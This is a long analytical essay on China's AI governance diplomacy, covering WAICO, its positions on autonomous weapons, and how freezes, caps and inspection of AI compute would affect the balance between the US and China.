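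The white paper also opposes the "abuse" of export controls. In 2021 China and like-minded countries proposed a General Assembly resolution against undue restrictions on peaceful technology, and the assembly adopted it again in two later sessions. China objects to how Washington uses export controls, not to the controls themselves, and the white paper praises China's own, including rules from December 2024 on goods with both civilian and military uses.

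### From the 2023 initiative to a new organisation

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, the day after the United States tightened its export controls on chips. The initiative calls for equal rights to develop AI and for testing AI systems according to their level of risk. It opposes technological monopolies and exclusive groups of countries. It also supports discussions within the UN framework about an international institution to govern AI, in a passage that MIRI quotes.

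China added an action plan in July 2025, published by Xinhua as *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It called AI "an international public good" and asked for a widely recognised safety framework. Both texts appeal to governments and companies, but include no enforcement, inspection or deadlines for safety measures.

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the same conference. Foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and admit any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

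A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation is based. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as independent and says it follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but WAICO is not a UN body. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the ceremony and called it a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative.

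The first members included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and ten African countries, according to Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*. The United States, Japan, India and the European Union's member states were not among them. Fudan University (2026) recorded that other countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, joined within weeks. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) gives a total of 38 members, about a fifth of the UN's membership.

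Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reports that China was the first to ratify the agreement, in November 2026. Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November, according to the Russian business site Klerk.ru.

Published descriptions of WAICO's work mention cooperation far more than restraint. The Russian news agency Interfax lists more consistent technical standards, systems that work together and support for open-source AI. A notice on the Kazakh site Zakon.kz adds that WAICO will deal with AI for civilian purposes only, which excludes weapons but could still cover a company's model that escaped human control.

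### Xi on loss of control

Xi gave his fullest speech on the subject, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), the day after the signing. He said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI would always stay under human control.

Xi publicly named one of the dangers that most worry American advocates of a slowdown, two months before Amodei's essay. But he did not propose slowing down. He compared AI in China to a horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability".

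In the same passage on safety, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept". He did not name the United States, but Fortune (2026) connects the phrase with China's complaints about American technology restrictions. On that reading, Xi was asking for access to technology as well as safety.

His only promises with numbers and a date were about aid. Over five years, China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars, build AI centres with six regional groups, and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system. The training, about 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world, may help those who attend, but it does not make any frontier model safer.

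| Text | Obligations | Verification | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | None binding | None | None |
| Action plan, 2025 | None binding | None | None for safety |
| White paper on military AI, 2025 | China's own pledges, none binding | None | None |
| WAICO agreement, 2026 | Cooperation among members; no known limits on models | None announced | None announced |
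| Xi's speech, 2026 | Pledges of aid | None | Five years, for the aid |

### Rules for everyone

Under China's approach, no country would have the kind of privileged status that the NPT gives the five recognised nuclear powers. Every government would help write the rules, and poorer countries would receive technology and training along with safety obligations. This appeals to governments that expect to use AI made elsewhere and do not want Washington to decide what they may buy.

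Universal rules also have a practical advantage over a US–Chinese deal. If only the US and China restricted a dangerous kind of AI, a company might move the work to another country, and people could still download models that others had already published.

But a universal process is slow. Xi wants a framework "at an early date" and also wants it to be based on consensus, which could let a single government hold up a strict rule. The nuclear test ban has a similar requirement and still has not taken effect after 30 years. Very few countries can train frontier models, so most of the governments involved would be negotiating limits on other countries' work.

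Another limit of China's approach is that WAICO does not cover military AI or include the United States. Jiang prefers direct talks with other nuclear states because he thinks a UN resolution on AI and nuclear weapons would face geopolitical obstacles. Pakistan, one of those states, is a founding member of WAICO, but the organisation would have to change its remit to take up military uses of AI. China's talks with Washington also suggest that it does not expect a universal process to deal with every AI issue.

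### Autonomous weapons

China mainly discusses autonomous weapons in a UN expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. Like the no-first-use pledge, this ban would restrict only how countries use the weapons.

China explained in a 2022 working paper which autonomous weapons it considers unacceptable. They have five features:

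- They are lethal.
- They act without human control throughout a mission.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill regardless of the target or the circumstances.
- They learn from their surroundings in ways that go beyond what people expected.

On the usual reading, a weapon must have all five characteristics to meet the definition. A swarm of drones that choose and attack their own targets would fall outside it if an officer could recall them, even if the officer had no time to check a single target. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate weapons, and few armies would want a weapon they could not switch off, so a ban on these terms would restrict China very little.

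China's 2022 paper accepted highly autonomous weapons as long as people could suspend them at any time, so the white paper's demand that people control "all relevant weapons systems" may be narrower than it sounds. A narrow ban might still be worth having because more military powers could agree to it, but it would not cover most of the weapons that worry its supporters.

### The military AI summits

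In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). China endorsed the general call to action at that year's summit in The Hague. It attended the September 2024 summit in Seoul but did not endorse the more detailed "blueprint for action". About 60 countries did, including the United States. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and neither China nor the United States was among them.

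None of these documents was legally binding. After Seoul, China's foreign ministry said its delegation had explained China's principles, and it pointed to the 2023 initiative. China's preference for the UN may be one reason for its refusal. The white paper mentions the UN expert group but not REAIM, and says rules written by "certain country blocs" cannot replace universal ones.

But this does not explain why China endorsed the call in The Hague, or why it signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which Britain organised in November 2023. Both came from outside the UN. China also abstained that month when a large majority in the General Assembly's disarmament committee backed a resolution on autonomous weapons. It seems to care about a text's content as well as its origin, and it was more comfortable with general principles than with detailed practices.

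The American refusal in 2026 makes China's position look less unusual, since both countries have large military AI programmes and preferred to keep their freedom of action. China made its Lima pledge on nuclear weapons two months after Seoul, so it was willing to accept a statement on military AI when it had negotiated the wording itself.

### Fairness or influence?

These proposals are consistent with the complaints China has made since the 1960s about unequal rules. MIRI presents the official statements as signs that Beijing is willing to coordinate. In 2023 China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments".

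China's record on chemical weapons and nuclear testing supports this reading, since it has sometimes paid a real price for universal rules.

Mokry's reading is less favourable. She thinks China wants to shape the rules in new fields, criticise the United States and appear responsible while avoiding limits that would bind both countries equally. The white paper uses "a certain country" or "this certain country" six times, each time clearly meaning the United States. It also calls for fairness for developing countries, although Mokry points out that Chinese-made weapons have spread in African wars.

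WAICO could also help China commercially. If members adopt standards that suit Chinese models and chips, Chinese companies will find it easier to sell to them. A Russian deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, said he hoped membership would help Russian AI products abroad, and China has much more to sell than Russia. China is behind the United States in frontier AI but far ahead of nearly every other WAICO member, so in this organisation it is the stronger party and writes the rules.

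Both motives are probably real, and they rarely conflict, because equal access to technology would be fairer to China and help it catch up. A concern for fairness explains China's opposition to chip controls and exclusive groups well, but not why China accepts inspection of its chemical plants and asks for verification in biology, yet has proposed nothing similar for AI. Part of the reason may be that nobody yet knows how to verify most limits on AI.

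WAICO could be a better test of China's motives. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes WAICO's leadership and governance as still unsettled after the signing. China could propose that every member require its companies to test frontier models for dangerous abilities before release and share the results with the other members. The rule would apply equally to all members, but nearly all of the burden would fall on Chinese companies.

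## Who would gain from a limit on AI computing power

None of China's AI proposals would limit how much computing power a country may own or use. China's nuclear history suggests that it would see such a limit as a way to protect the American lead. Whether China would be right depends on the form of the limit, as warhead limits show most clearly.

### Freezes, equal cuts and equal ceilings

In January 2026 the United States had about 5,042 nuclear warheads and China about 620.

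| Limit | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 5,042 | 620 | 8 to 1 |
| Both halve their arsenals | 2,521 | 310 | 8 to 1 |
| Equal ceiling of 1,000 | 1,000 (removes 4,042) | up to 1,000 (may add 380) | 1 to 1 if China builds up to the ceiling |

Halving the American and Chinese arsenals would cut the gap from 4,422 warheads to 2,211 but leave the ratio unchanged. It could also weaken China's deterrent. If a tenth of China's warheads survived a first strike and half of those got through missile defences, 31 would reach the attacker today and 15 or 16 after the cut. The drop would be smaller if the reduced American arsenal destroyed a smaller share of China's weapons.

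China would do best under the equal ceiling. About 1,300 of the American warheads are already retired, so the United States would give up about 2,700 usable ones, still far more than it has ever offered China. In 2020, Fu Cong set the condition that Washington cut its arsenal to China's level, which was in effect an equal ceiling of about 320 warheads.

### How much compute each country has

Estimates of AI computing power vary with what one counts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compares the large computing clusters its researchers could identify. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the San Francisco research group Epoch AI, uses customs records and production data to estimate where AI chips have ended up since 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts chips by owner. The Russian technology site ServerNews gives a ratio for training compute, relaying a report on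 a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

| What the estimate counts | United States | China | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known AI supercomputers, 2025 | 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
| Where compute has gone since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | 7 to 1 | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Who owned it at the end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% | 14 to 1 | Epoch AI, April 2026 |
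| Compute for training, 2026 | – | – | 16 to 1 | ServerNews |

The ownership figures leave out chips smuggled into China and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Researchers usually measure these in H100-equivalents, a unit named after an Nvidia chip. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts rented chips at about a fifth of Chinese compute in November 2026. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds because the country's computing infrastructure is opaque.

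The calculations below use 7 to 1, which includes the chips China makes itself and happens to be close to the ratio for warheads.

### A freeze on chip stocks

A freeze would preserve the American lead in both warheads and AI chips. China's nuclear arsenal has been growing while the American one has not, so a nuclear freeze would stop China from narrowing the gap. But the gap in AI chips seems to be widening, so a freeze on chips could keep China from falling further behind.

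ServerNews reports a forecast that China's compute will grow by a factor of 1.9, from 4.6 million H100-equivalents to 8.8 million in 2027. World capacity recently grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If American capacity grew that fast over the same period, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would rise from 7 to 1 to about 10 to 1. The forecast also predates the American rule of 16 November, which restricts renting compute. ChinaTalk estimates that each 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule blocks will put China's frontier compute a little more than one month further behind by the end of 2028.

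On these numbers, China would get better terms from a chip freeze now than from one in two years, whereas in nuclear weapons it gains by waiting. But Beijing may be more optimistic about its own chips than American analysts are. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-speed memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, though it also expects Nvidia to get much more computing power out of each unit of memory.

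A freeze would also have a drawback that a nuclear freeze does not. Kyle Chan of Brookings told a congressional committee that Beijing cares more about spreading AI through its economy than about AGI. If he is right, a freeze on chips would slow that spread, while restricting the most dangerous work less than a limit on frontier training would.

An equal ceiling on chips would look much better for China on paper. If each country were allowed twice China's current stock, the United States would have to remove about 70 per cent of its compute. But China would struggle to double its stock without American chips, whereas it can build 380 warheads by itself. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. A ceiling that allowed China to catch up would therefore be worth much less to it while export controls remained.

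### A cap on training runs

Negotiators could instead cap the amount of computation anyone may use to train a single model. Suppose the cap equals what 100,000 H100-equivalents can do in 100 days. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 and would need about four months for one such run. Epoch AI puts its capacity at 7 per cent of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 could finish the run in under nine days, and could do 14 of them while Horinger did one. (This assumes that both use all their chips for training and use them equally well.)

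The two countries could then train models of the same size, but American companies could try many more ideas and serve many more users. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly argues that export controls affect a whole AI industry more easily than they affect any single training run.

Who gains also depends on the level of the cap. If it were above the largest American training run so far, China could catch up before the cap constrained it. If it were lower, American companies would keep the models they had already trained, but Chinese companies could not use as much computing power to train their own. China was in a similar position when it signed the nuclear test ban after far fewer tests than the United States.

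### A pause at the frontier

A pause could mean that every company stops improving its models on the same day. The United States would then keep its lead, which Epoch AI estimates has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. Or a pause could mean that nobody may build a model better than today's best. Chinese companies could then keep working until they caught up, which, judging by the past, would take less than a year.

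The charge that a slowdown is containment fits a pause in which everyone stops at once, because that would preserve the American lead. Amodei's condition that the United States slow down only as far as its lead allows would also rule out waiting for China to overtake it. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask for a slowdown that lets China catch up, and American negotiators would have good reason to refuse.

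### Better algorithms and copied models

A fixed cap on computation becomes looser as researchers learn to train equally good models with less. If they halved the computation needed every year (an illustrative rate), a cap agreed in 2026 would by 2029 allow a model that would have needed eight times the cap in 2026. Negotiators would have to halve the cap every year to hold capability to the same limit. SALT had a similar gap, since it capped missile launchers but not the warheads they carried.

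It is hard to say which country would gain from a limit on computing power. DeepSeek became famous for getting more out of fewer chips, and Chinese companies have had more practice at this than American ones. But finding better algorithms also takes experiments, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that these are harder to run with less compute.

Even the unit used to measure computing power would favour one side. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times, because running agents also depends on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data. A limit on raw operations would leave room for improvements in both, which China would probably find harder to make because it is short of advanced memory.

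The gap between the two countries' models is also smaller than the gap in chips suggests. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open models, which anyone can download, had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Many of the leading open models are Chinese.

The lag may be longer than four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the lag could reach nine months as Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and American companies make their models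 harder to copy.

According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, researchers would expect China to be about 13 months behind the United States based on computing power alone, but its best models are only about six and a half months behind. Copying explains much of this difference. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap, which is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. These figures are consistent, since if a 16-fold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months, a fourfold advantage is worth about half that.

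The United States would therefore gain less from a chip freeze than the 7-to-1 ratio implies, unless the agreement also covered distillation. China would depend more on continued access to American models, as it never did on new American warheads, and would lose some of its ability to catch up if American companies stopped producing better models to copy.

### What inspectors would learn

A limit on chips would require someone to count them, and outsiders can already do much of this for a large data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows the site's construction through satellite images. Blurred fans on the cooling towers and cars parked outside were signs that a building had started operating. A local government notice revealed the progress of another building. Epoch combined this evidence with company statements and a model of the cooling equipment to estimate that the site had 170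 megawatts of computing equipment by August 2026.

Secrecy protects a data centre much less than it protects a missile. A large data centre is used in peacetime, and its buildings and cooling towers are hard to hide. An attacker would learn little more from an inspector's report about where the data centres at Horinger are. The main exception is sabotage of the kind described in "Superintelligence Strategy", because inspectors might reveal which building was training the most advanced model. A country with fewer large sites would also lose a larger share of its capacity with each site it lost.

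China has a better reason to hide where its chips came from. Inspectors who found smuggled Nvidia chips could help Washington trace the sellers and cut off the supply. 80,000 Hours reports that after Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. Rented chips are also vulnerable, since three data centres in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94 per cent of the foreign capacity that Epoch has linked to Chinese tenants, according to ChinaTalk.

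Secrecy therefore protects China's supply of chips more than the chips themselves. China's objection to inspections would be much weaker if an agreement also relaxed export controls or barred the use of inspection reports to enforce them. Its fear of exposing its missiles would be harder to address.

A cap on training runs would need more intrusive inspection, because inspectors would have to check what the chips were computing. They might learn how a company trains its models, or get close enough to steal the weights. American companies have better models, so they would have more to lose from Chinese inspectors than Chinese companies would from American ones. The stronger side may therefore have more to fear from inspection, whereas in nuclear arms control the weaker side did. If both sides trusted an international inspectorate, it could help them both by reporting only whether a run had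 exceeded the cap.

### Would China gain by cheating?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, which the National Institute for Public Policy published in July, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reverse the Chinese complaint. They claim that China strongly prefers limits on AI for two reasons. First, it is behind in models and hardware, so it would benefit from slowing everyone else down. Second, it intends to cheat. American law would make American companies obey a treaty, they argue, but the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China did. They compare this expected cheating with German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements.

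How much China could gain by cheating depends on the limit. If it secretly added a third to its chips under a freeze, about the share of its compute that may already be smuggled, the American advantage would fall from 7.2:1 to 5.4:1. To reach parity, China would have to hide about six times its declared stock. Even a million hidden H100-equivalents would need about 2,100 megawatts at the rate of power use Epoch estimates for Horinger, or 12 more sites of that size. China could scatter the chips among smaller sites, but they would then be much less useful for training frontier models.

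A cap on training runs would be easier to break secretly, but the United States could break it faster. A run ten times larger than the cap in the earlier example would take Horinger more than three years and Colossus 2 less than three months. Dodge and Hochberg would probably reply that American companies obey the law. A court or a journalist is indeed more likely to expose a violation in the United States than in China. But the United States could also leave the agreement lawfully, as it left the ABM and INF treaties.

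Dodge and Hochberg also argue that inspectors cannot verify limits on computing power, since the same model can draft a legal document and a phishing attack. This is a good objection to limits on how people use AI, but a weaker one to limits that inspectors would check by counting chips. Their preferred policy, denying chips to China as broadly as possible, would require the United States to trace much of the hardware that those inspectors would count. They disclose that an AI model, Claude, largely wrote the section of the article that contains the argument about verification.

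China's conduct does not fit Dodge and Hochberg's account of its preferences very well. A government that wanted limits to slow the United States would presumably have proposed some, and China's plans for AI contain none. Its state newspaper attacked Amodei's slowdown. In 1982 China asked the superpowers to halve their arsenals, but in its published AI proposals it asks for access to technology, not for the United States to reduce its compute. This supports Dodge and Hochberg's narrower claim that Beijing wants AI governance to spread technology to China and its partners.

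The evidence about cheating is more mixed. Smuggling on this scale shows that Chinese buyers know how to evade restrictions, and the Chinese government has not stopped them. Anthropic argues that Chinese companies stay close to American ones partly by exploiting loopholes and distilling their models. 80,000 Hours cites its claim that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. But Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, and China rejects the accusation of malicious distillation. The chip controls are also American rules that China never accepted, and much of the renting was legal.

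China has a better record with treaties it has joined. It has accepted hundreds of inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention and has announced no nuclear tests since 1996, although the American accusation that it has tested since then remains unresolved. This record makes Dodge and Hochberg's certainty that China would cheat hard to justify. Inspection would still be necessary, because many private companies would also have to keep an AI agreement, and some have spent years getting around limits on chips.

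Beijing sometimes restricts China's compute itself, which complicates the Chinese argument that limits protect the leader. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that China in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200, a chip the United States had approved for sale, to make companies use domestic alternatives. Large numbers of H200s are reportedly in Hong Kong and could still enter. A government that mainly wanted to close the gap with the United States quickly would have let companies buy them, so Beijing seems willing to fall further behind for a while to depend less on American chips. A freeze on chip stocks would stop China from adding domestic capacity to replace that dependence, so Beijing could have reason to refuse a freeze even if it kept the gap from widening.
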